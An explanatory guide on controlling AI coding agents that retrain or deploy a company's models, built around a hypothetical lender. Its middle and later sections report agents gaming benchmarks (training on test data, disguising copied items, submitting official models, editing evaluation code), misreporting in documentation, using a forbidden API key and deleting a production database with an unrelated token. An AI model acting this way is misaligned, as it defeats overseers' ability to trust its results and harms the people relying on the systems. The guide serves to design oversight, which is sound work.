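# Governing AI agents that retrain or replace a company's models: approval, logging and rollback

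## What it means for an AI agent to change a company's model

Many companies use statistical models to make routine decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, which card payments look fraudulent, and how much stock to order. A model is deployed when a live business process uses its outputs. Deployed models become less accurate as conditions change from those in their training data, so companies periodically have to build and deploy new versions. This used to take a data scientist and an engineer, but coding agents can now do the work of both. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls cloud services over many steps to finish a task. Since late 2025, cloud companies have offered agents whose tasks include training other models.

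An agent-initiated change is any change to a deployed model that an agent proposed or carried out, regardless of who approved it. The term includes changes where the agent drafts a new version and a person releases it, as well as changes the agent makes entirely on its own.

A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 loan applications a day. Its credit model, version 14, estimates each applicant's probability of default (failure to repay), and the lender approves everyone below 8%. On an ordinary day, it approves 1,200 applications. An agent with access to the lender's cloud account detects that version 14 is losing accuracy, trains version 15, and is ready to deploy it.

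### Version 15, from alert to live traffic

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems, divides the delivery of a model into eight steps, from extracting data to monitoring the model in use. When every step is manual, a data scientist runs experimental code by hand and gives engineers the trained model as a file, and a new version goes live a couple of times a year. Version 15 goes through much the same steps at a different speed.

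The process begins with drift, a fall in a model's accuracy because the world no longer matches its training data. At the lender, drift used to go unnoticed unless an analyst compared old scores with the loans that had since gone bad. Google Cloud notes that manual set-ups often keep no record of predictions, so there are no old scores to compare. An agent can run the comparison every night. It can also monitor incoming applications, which matters in lending because a default takes months to appear, whereas a jump in the share of self-employed applicants is visible within the week.

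An agent can now also choose the data a model learns from. A person used to decide which months of loans to include and how to treat rejected applicants, who have no repayment record. An agent can make those choices and write the query itself. AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker Data Agent for analytics and AI/ML development* (2025) describes an agent that uses the company's own data catalogue to turn plain-language requests into code and execution plans. This is the available product closest to the lender's kind of work, since most of the newer ones concern language models. The choice of data is easy to overlook in a log or a review, but the same training code produces quite different models when it is run on the last six months of loans instead of the last three years.

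Before agents, a data scientist wrote the training script, chose the settings and booked the machines. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts openly available models, gave Anthropic's Claude instructions and scripts for the whole job. The agent checks the format of the dataset, picks the hardware, submits the job to rented processors and publishes the result. The demonstration run, on a very small language model, cost about thirty cents and had an estimated duration of 20 minutes. Before submitting the job, the agent shows the user the hardware, the expected time and cost and the destination of the finished model, and asks whether to go ahead. Approving the job also approves publication, because the upload follows automatically. The user therefore consents before there is a model to evaluate, and the agent holds a token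 with write access from the start.

The data scientist used to test the new model on loans held back from training. Google Cloud recommends also checking that the new model beats the live one, that its accuracy holds up across different segments of the data, and that it works with the serving system. An agent can run all of these tests. It can also write them, which gives it more power. AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI* describes an agent that does this. The user sets requirements for quality, speed and cost, and approves the steps that cost money. The agent builds the evaluation from the user's data, labels most of the records itself, sends the doubtful ones to human experts and ranks the candidate models on a leaderboard. This is a vendor's description of its own product. It concerns generative models and gives no figure for how often the agent gets the evaluation right.

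Version 15 is now a candidate, a new or altered model that nobody has yet approved for live use. It goes into the model registry, the catalogue that stores each model version with its status and history. A data scientist used to upload the file and fill in the details. In MLflow, an open-source registry, one line of code now registers the model, assigns the next version number and links the version to its training run. A tag can mark the version as pending or approved.

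The last step is promotion, which makes a candidate the version serving live traffic. An engineer used to do this, usually after load tests and a trial on part of the traffic. In MLflow, promotion can be as simple as moving an alias. The lender gives version 14 the alias "champion", and its scoring service loads whichever version has that alias. Once the alias is moved to version 15, the service scores the next applicants with the new model. An agent with permission to edit the registry can move the alias with a single command. The "approved" tag is a separate field, so the agent can promote a version that lacks it unless the lender has built a check that requires the tag.

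Some vendors now sell the whole chain. In *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026), AWS promises that coding agents will help developers "from use case definition to production deployment". After deployment, the customization service also scores live traffic against the user's original standard, and the requests that fall short become the dataset for the next round. At the lender, such a loop would start work on version 16 as soon as version 15 was live.

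### Changes that leave the model file alone

Version 15 is an example of retraining, because the algorithm and inputs stay the same and only the learned numbers inside the model differ. Replacement is a bigger change. The lender might swap its scoring formula for a different type of model, or for one it has bought, and would then have to work out again how to explain a refusal to a customer. People who talk about changing a model usually mean one of these two, but there are at least four other ways to change what the lender decides without changing the file in the registry.

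The simplest change an agent can make is to move the decision threshold, here the 8% cut-off. Suppose version 15 replaces version 14 and the cut-off stays the same. A decision changes only if the two versions score the same applicant on opposite sides of 8%. If 50 people a day who would have got a loan are now refused, and 30 who would have been refused now get one, 80 of the 2,000 decisions change, or 4%. Now suppose the company keeps version 14 but the cut-off drops to 6%. Everyone with a score from 6% up to 8% is now refused. If there are 240 such people a day, 12% of decisions change, all of them to refusals, and daily approvals fall from 1,200 to 960. Moving the threshold changes three times as many decisions as replacing the model, and it only requires editing one digit in a settings file, with no training run or new registry entry.

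The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any model with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the decision for every applicant whose score lies between the old and new values, and lenders tend to have many applicants near the cut-off. Retraining usually raises some scores and lowers others, and most of these shifts don't cross the cut-off. But if version 15 scored every applicant two percentage points higher than version 14, leaving the cut-off at 8% would produce the same 240 refusals as lowering it to 6% under version 14. The lender therefore needs to compare decisions on the same applicants before and after a change.

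A harness is the set of instructions, tools and settings around a model that shape its behaviour without altering its weights (the learned numbers). Version 14 has little of one, but suppose the lender also uses a language model to extract monthly income from payslips, and version 14 takes that figure as an input. If an agent edits the language model's instructions so that it extracts income after tax instead of before tax, nearly every applicant will appear to earn less the next morning.

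Routing decides which model handles which case. The lender may send people with less than a year of credit history to a second model. If an agent changes one year to two, applicants with between one and two years of history also go to the second model, which applies different rules. Routing between language models is now sold as a product. According to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), a routing service on Amazon's Bedrock platform estimates how hard a question is and sends easy tasks to cheaper models. A payslip reader that uses such a service might use one model for a clean scan and another for a crumpled photograph.

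Finally, an agent can change the serving container, the packaged software that loads the model file and answers requests. If the container's old library replaced a missing income with the average and an updated one replaces it with zero, version 14 can give different predictions even though its file hasn't changed. Google Cloud warns of a related fault, training-serving skew, which can arise when data scientists prepare a model's inputs for training and engineers have to supply them separately in live service.

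*The Biggest AI Governance Risks Begin After Deployment* (Tyagi, 2026) describes an assistant that answered questions from a company's internal documents and was moved to a platform with slightly different settings for indexing and searching text. Answers to common questions changed little. On specialised questions, the search returned weaker evidence, but the answers still sounded plausible. An ordinary migration checklist could have passed the move, because the services were running, response times were acceptable and no major errors appeared. Tyagi concludes that a material platform change calls for fresh validation. This is one engineer's account of document search, without measurements, but the same problem can arise in lending, because checks that a service is running do not compare its answers with those it gave before the change.

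For control purposes, the lender should treat all six as changes to a deployed model, even though the EU AI Act defines a modified system more narrowly.

### Pipelines, agents and suppliers

Automatic retraining is older than coding agents. Google Cloud describes pipelines that retrain a model on a schedule, when new data arrives, when performance drops or when the inputs shift. The pipeline first checks the incoming data. If columns are missing or unexpected, it stops for people to investigate, and if the data's statistics have changed markedly, it retrains. It then compares the new model with the live one and deploys the new one if it performs better. The lender could have got a version 15 this way overnight, without an agent. But every run of the pipeline follows rules that people wrote in advance and anyone can read.

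An agent also chooses the procedure. After the same drift alert, it may retrain the model, drop a data source, switch to another algorithm, or keep the model and change the decision cut-off. AWS advertises an agent that chooses between a better prompt, better data and further training, and tries the cheapest fix first. Approving one version is therefore a weaker check on later ones, because a lender that has examined an agent's version 15 knows rather little about how the agent will produce version 16, whereas one that has examined a fixed pipeline knows a good deal about how the next fifty models will be produced.

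Scheduled retraining and agent-initiated changes can also overlap. An agent might edit the retraining pipeline, for instance by loosening the rule for when a new model counts as better than the live one. Later retrainings would still run on schedule and look routine, but they should be classed as agent-initiated because they depend on the agent's edit. The lender will recognise them only if it monitors the pipeline's code as closely as the models.

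In the third case, the model changes without any action inside the company. Suppose the payslip reader runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier replaces it with a newer model. Extracted incomes shift a little, and credit scores shift with them. Suppliers of hosted language models commonly offer both dated versions, which stay fixed until the supplier withdraws them, and general names that always lead to the latest version. A lender that uses the general name gets every update without being asked. A lender that uses a dated version can test the successor before switching, but must do so before the old version is withdrawn. Either way, the lender has no copy of the old model, so it can go back only for as long as the supplier allows. As a cheap precaution, the lender can run the same few hundred payslips through the reader every day and look for differences in the results.

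When something goes wrong, "the model updated automatically" might describe any of these. Depending on which one happened, the people who need to act are the engineers who wrote the pipeline, whoever gave the agent its permissions, or the manager of the supplier's contract.

### The change-management cycle and its roles

Companies used change management to alter live systems long before machine learning. The basic process has five steps: request, assessment, approval, implementation and review. For version 15, someone requests the change and gives falling accuracy as the reason. Someone works out what the change will affect and how badly it could go. A person with authority approves or refuses it. Someone carries it out, and later someone checks whether accuracy recovered.

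DataRobot's *Approval process* describes a commercial product that covers most of this cycle. Whoever sets up a deployment rates its importance from low to critical. To replace the model, the deployment's owner submits the change with a comment, and an administrator gets an email, reads a summary and either approves the change or asks for revisions. The software then applies the change at once or waits for the owner to do so. It records each change, who made it and who reviewed it, and nobody can create and approve a deployment from the same account. However, the workflow operates only where a company has switched it on, and a new deployment can make predictions while it waits for approval. DataRobot recommends but does not require talking to the administrator first. The product's review also takes place before the change, whereas the review at the end of the five-step cycle takes place afterwards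 and, for loans, may have to wait months for the first defaults.

The cycle involves four roles. The model owner answers for the use of the model and its consequences; at the lender this might be the head of consumer credit. The developer builds and alters the model. The validator tests it independently and can declare it unfit, and the operator keeps it running and carries out promotions. An agent that trained version 15 has done the developer's work. If it also wrote the tests and moved the alias, it has done the validator's and the operator's work too, and the validation is no longer independent. An agent cannot be the model owner, because it cannot answer to a customer or a regulator. Tyagi writes that "capability is not authority," meaning that a model may be technically able to select an action without the company having authorised it to act.

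These roles are also often weak before a company introduces agents. A piece in CDO Magazine describes how, before launch, data science builds the model, engineering deploys it, and legal and risk teams complete their reviews. After launch, there may be nobody who owns the full response when complaints rise or false alarms multiply. Tyagi also reports that responsibility is scattered, and recommends a named business owner, a named technical owner and a clear path for escalating incidents. Retraining and replacement happen after launch, so a lender that lets an agent do them without first naming these owners has nobody to receive the agent's request.

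Suppose that the agent moves the alias to version 15 at two in the morning. Whether the lender is still in control depends first on which person or test had to approve the move, and whether the agent could have made it without that approval. It also depends on logging. By breakfast, some 200 applicants may have had a decision from the new model, and the lender must be able to tell from the log which ones, what data version 15 was trained on and who authorised its creation. Finally, someone must have the right to restore version 14 at that hour and know what else to restore, because moving the alias back restores the old model file but not any cut-off that the agent changed.

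## How well coding agents retrain and deploy models, and how they go wrong

The lender could accept loose controls if agents reliably trained good models and deployed them correctly. Much of the evidence comes from tests with small language models, though one set of experiments used tables of numbers, which is closer to credit scoring. In these tests, agents did hours of technical work without help, but they left out safeguards that an experienced engineer would have added. Many also raised their test scores without improving the models.

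### From one sentence to a trained model

In December 2025, Hugging Face released a "skill" for Claude, a set of instructions and scripts for training models that leaves most of the technical decisions to the agent. The user can type a single sentence naming a model and a dataset. The agent then chooses the hardware, adapts the training script and sets up a page where the user can track the training error. For models above three billion weights, it switches to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The user can name the training method or let the agent choose. In the demonstration, the user asked only for "instruction following", and the agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.

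The agent can use machines rented from Hugging Face to check the dataset's format, run a trial on 100 examples, train the full model, and convert the finished model to run on the user's own computer. These jobs run in the background, so the user can close the terminal. Hugging Face puts the cost at $15 to $40 for a model of three to seven billion weights. It says in one place that the skill can handle models of up to 70 billion weights, and in another that the limit is about seven billion.

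The agent publishes the finished model to a repository under the user's name on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for storing and sharing models. The model affects nobody until a program loads it. But programs can load models by repository name, and a service that always loads the newest contents of a repository would pick up whatever the agent published there. If the lender's payslip reader worked that way, publishing a model would also promote it, and it would go live the next time the service restarted.

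Hugging Face reports no test scores for the model that came out of the demonstration.

### Deploying a model on Amazon's cloud

Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* (2026) describes what happened when one of the company's engineers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deploy a small language model for an internal app. SageMaker is Amazon's service for training and running models, and an endpoint is the address at which a running model answers requests. The engineer used Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model and asked it to write a plan first and log every action.

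The agent began well: it found the right account and region in the local settings, wrote its plan and waited for approval, and looked for an existing set of permissions before trying to create one. Then it chose TGI, a serving container that had been the usual choice for years but that Hugging Face had since retired. The available builds were older than the model's design, so the endpoint failed its health check. The agent tried a newer build, which also failed. It switched to another container, vLLM, only after four failed endpoints and about 80 minutes, and Amazon charged for processor time on each failure.

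The endpoint that finally worked had no alarms and no autoscaling (adding machines when traffic rises). It ran on one machine that would cost about $730 a month even if nobody used it. The agent also wrote a README, a file explaining how the system works, in which it wrongly recommended TGI, the container it had just spent over an hour failing to use. The log it wrote in the same session was accurate. At the lender, an engineer trying to restore version 14 in the middle of the night might well open the README first.

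The failure on a second request was less obvious. The engineer asked for a newer kind of model, released less than a month earlier, and the agent wrote a tidy deployment script around TGI, which cannot run that kind of model. The agent noted that TGI might not support the model but left the engineer to find out whether it did.

The engineer then wrote six skills, which are short files of instructions and helper scripts that the agent loads when needed. One tells it to look up the current container in Amazon's catalogue instead of relying on memory. Another supplies default alarms and scaling rules. The skills changed the agent's harness but not its model. Given the original request again, the agent chose vLLM before creating anything, and the endpoint was running in about eight minutes. The agent set three alarms, allowed for a second machine and asked before spending money. Its plan and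 scripts matched what it had run. When the engineer had finished, the agent deleted the endpoint and checked that it was gone.

The agent also dealt with two problems that the skills did not cover in detail. Amazon refused its request for the newest container version, so it used a fallback listed in the skill and logged the reason. The answer to its test request broke off halfway, which simply checking that the endpoint responded would have missed. The agent traced the fault to a length limit and reported it.

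This is one engineer's trial, and he wrote the skills after seeing what went wrong without them. He reports that the agent was consistent on every model he tried, but he describes only one run with the skills in any detail. The skills also favour Hugging Face's own containers. Still, his diagnosis is plausible. The agent planned and debugged competently but lacked recent facts, which someone can write down. The lender has many such facts that no general-purpose model could have learned in training, such as which library fills in a missing income and who should get the alert at two in the morning.

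### PostTrainBench: ten hours on one processor

A working endpoint can still serve a poor model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can train good ones. Each agent had to raise a base language model's score on one named test. A base model has learned from raw text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours, an internet connection and a single H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, but no starter code, training data or suggested method. Pairing four base models with seven tests gave 28 tasks, and the leading agents did each task three times.

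In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Google model better at writing short programs. It collected about 203,000 examples and wrote a filter to keep the test problems out of them. The first training attempt hit a time limit after nearly six hours, less than halfway through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, repaired a missing settings file and used the remaining time for one more round of training. The Google model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37.3%. Charges for the agent's own model came to $4.62, not including the cost of the processor.

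In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The developers' own versions of the same models, trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' training produced smaller gains, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling (writing a correct command for another program). The scores below, from Rank and colleagues, are percentages averaged over the four base models.

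| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
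| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The third column makes the agent's result less impressive. A base model often fails because it gives its answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training, raising the average from 7.5% to 18.1%. The best agent's remaining lead of about five points comes entirely from function calling, since its gains and losses on the other six tests roughly cancel out. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because its models had to answer without examples on most tests.

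Agents did beat the official models on a few narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. With another base model, SmolLM3-3B, an agent reached 91% against the official version's 84%. A third win, 33% against 31% on graduate science, is a difference of about nine questions out of 448 and could easily be luck. The developers of the official models used far more computing power, but they were building general assistants, whereas the agents only had to do well on one test.

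Retraining a credit model is more like these narrow tasks than like building a general assistant, because the lender already has a working algorithm and one main measure of accuracy. An agent may therefore do better on version 15 than the 23.2% average suggests. It may also neglect whatever the measure leaves out, such as stable treatment of self-employed applicants.

Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Anthropic's own evaluation had found that it did not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The best agent in the ICML 2026 conference version scored 27.9%, which is 4.7 points above the March result. The two results look comparable because the hardware, the time limit and the official models' score of 51.1% are unchanged, and the increase is well above the 1.8-point spread between Opus 4.6's repeated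 runs.

### Cheating on the benchmark

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. Rank and colleagues told the agents not to train on test data, alter the evaluation code or substitute another model for the one supplied. A separate language model then examined the code and data of each run. If it found a violation, the run received the base model's score.

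Rank and colleagues count 23 flags for training on test data among the agents they added in later rounds of testing. The flags were spread over five agents, and Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs. The crudest method was to download the test and train on it, as MiniMax M2.5 did with all 448 graduate science questions, which it repeated ten times so that the model would memorise them. Other agents copied test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 changed only the function names in copied programming problems, which would defeat a simple search for the originals.

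Some of the flagged behaviour looks much more like ordinary work. Opus 4.6 examined which function-calling questions its model got wrong and generated training data aimed at those failures. Developers routinely do this, and it is good practice as long as they keep a separate test for the final score. If the lender's agent studied the loans that version 15 misjudged in the test set and added similar ones to the training data, the logged work would look like diligent development, but the test score would no longer predict how the model treats new applicants.

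GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, with three of the four base models. The public copy of the test has a section labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and the agent often missed this. The 89% result came from the same agent and test. That run presumably passed the check, because a flagged run would have received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can miss violations, so the 89% should be treated with some caution.

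After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted as its own work the official version of the model it was supposed to improve. It openly stated the reason in a note in its script. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, Claude also downloaded an official model, and an OpenAI Codex agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score.

One agent also made unauthorised use of an API key, a credential that gives a program access to a paid service. Rank and colleagues had supplied the key for running the evaluation and had explicitly told agents to use it for nothing else. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that generating training data with the key was forbidden. Around the seventh hour, after a series of failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text available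 to the model, as can happen in a long session.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the top scorer had the most flags. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

### Shortcuts in tables of data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, ran an experiment closer to the lender's work. They generated tables with 50 numeric columns and asked agents to predict a target value as accurately as possible on a test set the agents could see. Each table contained a shortcut that improved the score on this test but not on a second, hidden one, so a large gap between the two scores showed that a model had relied on the shortcut.

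One task allowed a shortcut because the same entities, such as customers, appeared in both the training data and the visible test. The target was y = β·x + b + noise, where β·x is the part a model can learn from the columns x, and b is a fixed amount for each entity that is unrelated to those columns. A model that learns β can predict reasonably well for any entity. A model can also average each entity's past targets, which captures b too and makes the visible score look excellent. The hidden test contained only new entities, which had no past targets to average.

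The lender could create this problem by accident. Many borrowers take out several loans, so if an agent splits the loans randomly into training and test sets, some borrowers will appear in both sets. Version 15 could then score well by recognising returning customers, even if it is no better than version 14 at assessing new ones.

In the second task, rows in the visible test had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were set by coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn. Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on tables of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows, for about 1,260 runs, and had two language models judge each result. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips. Opus 4.6 had the highest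 rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Larger tables reduced the overall rate, from 70.7% at 100 rows to 47.9% at 100,000, but did not help on the task with repeated entities.

The 57.1% is best read as the share of runs that produced a model that looked better than it was, which matters more to the lender than whether the agent broke a rule. These percentages do not measure how often agents disobeyed. In half of the runs, the instructions asked for the best score and did not mention this kind of shortcut, and a person given them might reasonably have used the customer averages. The judges also counted models that came to depend on a shortcut through ordinary optimisation, but they did not count an agent that broke the rules by reading the test answers if its final model did not use them.

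In the other half of the runs, the instructions included a validity rule that warned against duplicates, overlapping entities and similar shortcuts. This lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Where both judges found reward hacking, six of the seven agents had shown awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of cases but still submitted the model.

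Written instructions worked much better in the SageMaker trial, probably because the skills supplied facts that the agent needed to finish its task. Following the validity rule, by contrast, meant accepting a worse score on the measure that the agent had been told to improve. Small trials by Prasad and colleagues complicate this explanation. When they removed the explicit prohibitions from PostTrainBench's instructions, the agent cheated in four runs out of five, while four runs with the prohibitions in place showed no cheating. Prohibitions may therefore work better in some settings than in others, but nine runs with different models and time limits are too few and too varied to establish this. The lender should write the rule down, since that takes little effort, but should not count on the agent to follow it.

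### From the test bench to the lender

None of these experiments gave an agent a model that a business already relied on, so they provide no estimate of how often an agent would replace a live model without permission. Rank and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether agents would evade oversight or plant hidden behaviour in the models they train. *PostTrainBench* notes in the summary of its conference version that the cheating did no real harm in a controlled setting.

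The misused API key is probably the closest parallel to the lender's case. An agent was given a credential for one purpose and told not to use it for another, but it did so anyway when its task was going badly. The lender would face the same risk if it let an agent edit the registry and relied on an instruction to keep it from moving the "champion" alias.

The test conditions could make agents look better or worse than they would in practice. PostTrainBench and BAITBENCH both told agents to work alone, and BAITBENCH told them never to pause to ask whether to continue. An agent that can ask may behave better, as Claude did when it waited for approval of its SageMaker plan. Prasad and colleagues also planted a shortcut in every table, so their rates apply only where a shortcut exists. They call the overall rate a lower bound on how often agents will take an available shortcut, but three invented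 tasks with rates from 16.3% to 82.5% provide little support for that claim.

The researchers could compare the visible score with a hidden one as soon as a run ended, but the lender has to wait to see which loans default. If version 15 got its test score through a shortcut and the lender deployed it because of that score, it would score about 180,000 applications in its first 90 days, before many of the resulting loans had time to default.

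## Which identities may write to a deployed model

A cloud service decides whether to carry out a command by checking the permissions of the identity that sent it, regardless of the instructions in an agent's prompt. Agents sometimes ignored written rules in tests, so the lender needs permissions that block the agent from promoting version 15.

### An agent on an engineer's login

The quickest way to set up an agent is to run it on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's login. Suppose the agent that trained version 15 uses the account of Anna, an engineer at the lender, who may approve candidates her colleagues trained. A rule against approving one's own work would stop the agent from approving version 15 from her account. But if a colleague also runs an agent under his login, each agent can approve what the other trained. The registry would then show that Anna and her colleague had checked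 each other's work when neither had looked at it.

The log becomes unreliable too. If it showed that Anna moved the alias, an investigator could not tell whether she did it, her agent did it, or someone had stolen her password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents running commands as their users undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. The lender also could not shut out the agent without locking out Anna.

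API keys cause a similar problem. NIST points out that a static key does not prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Coding agents routinely read files like these.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The case shows what an agent can do with a credential created for another purpose, although it involved a database rather than a model.

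The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds.

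Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, explains that the token had account scope, which gave it access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway did not offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make it obvious which to pick. Railway's dashboard would have held the deletion for 48 hours, but the API carried it out at once.

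Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed the volume's backups had been deleted too. He had restored a three-month-old copy. That Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and the API call had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. He says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported that the data had been restored, "apparently in full". Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API as well.

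Abdelwahab is the better source on the token and the recovery because Railway could inspect its own systems and he wrote after the outcome was known, though he was also defending his employer. Crane published a statement in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane says the rules it listed were consistent with those in its instructions, so the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

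Narrow permissions for the agent's own account would not have protected the database, because the agent used a different credential, so the lender also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes that separate tool servers hold the credentials, carry out permitted requests and never return a secret to the agent. Code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no credentials. The paper's design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but it would suit the lender too.

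### An identity of its own

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates it. At the lender, the agent would have an account called "credit-retraining-agent". A separate record would state that Anna had authorised it to train candidate replacements for the credit model until the end of the year. The log could then show which actions the agent took on Anna's behalf and which she took herself.

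OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access, can enforce this. In the version Podala Narasimha describes, a gateway between the agent and the company's systems exchanges Anna's token for a narrower one that names both her and the agent. A service then allows an action only if both have the right to do it. Anna can approve candidates but the agent cannot, so a request to approve version 15 fails. If Anna moves to another department and loses access to the loan records, the agent also loses it when acting for her.

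The exchange needs a token from Anna, who will probably be asleep when a drift alert arrives at night. For overnight runs, the lender needs a standing delegation with a list of permitted actions and an expiry date. This is a weaker control because Anna authorises a type of work in advance and does not know about each run when it starts.

A recorded delegation also lets the lender enforce separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it. If Anna delegated the training of version 15, she is in effect one of its developers, and someone else should approve it. The registry or deployment software should compare the people behind the accounts as well as the account names. Otherwise, Anna could have one agent train the model and another approve it.

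The agent's credentials should expire soon after its task ends. A four-hour token could cover a training run and would be useless to anyone who found it in a log the following week. NIST also mentions tokens that work only with a private cryptographic key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

A separate identity also gives the lender a way to stop the agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a May 2026 workshop where participants noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Revoking the agent's credentials can end its access to all of them at once, but only if it has no spare token like the one at PocketOS.

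### NIST's work so far

NIST has set out principles for agent identity but has not yet published detailed instructions for applying them. Its project began in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how a company can apply least privilege (granting only the rights a task needs) when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do, and how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when a human must authorise its actions. One of their three suggested use cases, agents that develop and deploy software, is close to the lender's situation.

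The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets based partly on them. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with worked examples from its own laboratories, and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as open for comments. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

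In September, NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on protecting access tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that they cover token lifetimes, revocation and logging, including for automated services. The guidelines make cloud customers responsible for managing their own access policies and reviewing permissions, so the lender still has to decide what its agent may do to a credit model.

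### Seven permissions for version 15

The agent needs to read loan records but should not be able to alter them. It also should not see the loans the lender has set aside for the final test, because agents in BAITBENCH often took shortcuts that worked only on the visible test. Without read access to those loans, the agent cannot copy them into its training data or study which ones version 15 gets wrong.

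The agent may start training jobs, up to a spending limit. Each job runs the agent's code under a separate identity. If that identity can write to production storage, the agent can do so too by adding a line to the training script. The job's rights should therefore be no broader than the agent's.

The agent may also register version 15 as a candidate, since a new entry in the registry does not affect any applicant. The agent should be able to add versions but not replace existing ones.

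Permission to change a version's status should depend on the new status. The agent can safely mark version 15 as pending, or withdraw it after finding a fault, but only the approver's identity should be able to mark it as approved.

The right to move the "champion" alias should belong to a deployment service, an ordinary program with fixed rules that checks for a valid approval of the exact model version before moving the alias. Engineers should not hold this right in their daily accounts, because an agent could use it through those accounts. An engineer who needs it in an emergency can use a separate account that alerts others when someone logs in.

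The agent should not be able to edit the live endpoint, because the endpoint's settings can determine which model file it loads. The agent may edit a test endpoint freely, since failures there like those in Hugging Face's SageMaker trial would not affect applicants.

The agent also should not be able to delete old versions, because the lender will return to version 14 if version 15 turns out badly. A separate clean-up job can remove old versions on a schedule. Railway's 48-hour delay would be too short here, because defaults take months to appear. Model files for credit scoring are usually small enough to keep for years.

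### What MLflow and SageMaker can enforce

The lender can grant these rights separately only if its registry allows it. MLflow's open-source server does not check who is calling it unless the operator turns on access control. Its basic access control gives each account read, edit or manage rights over each named model. The edit right covers adding a version, changing its tags and moving an alias, so if the agent can register version 15 under the live model's name, it can also promote that version.

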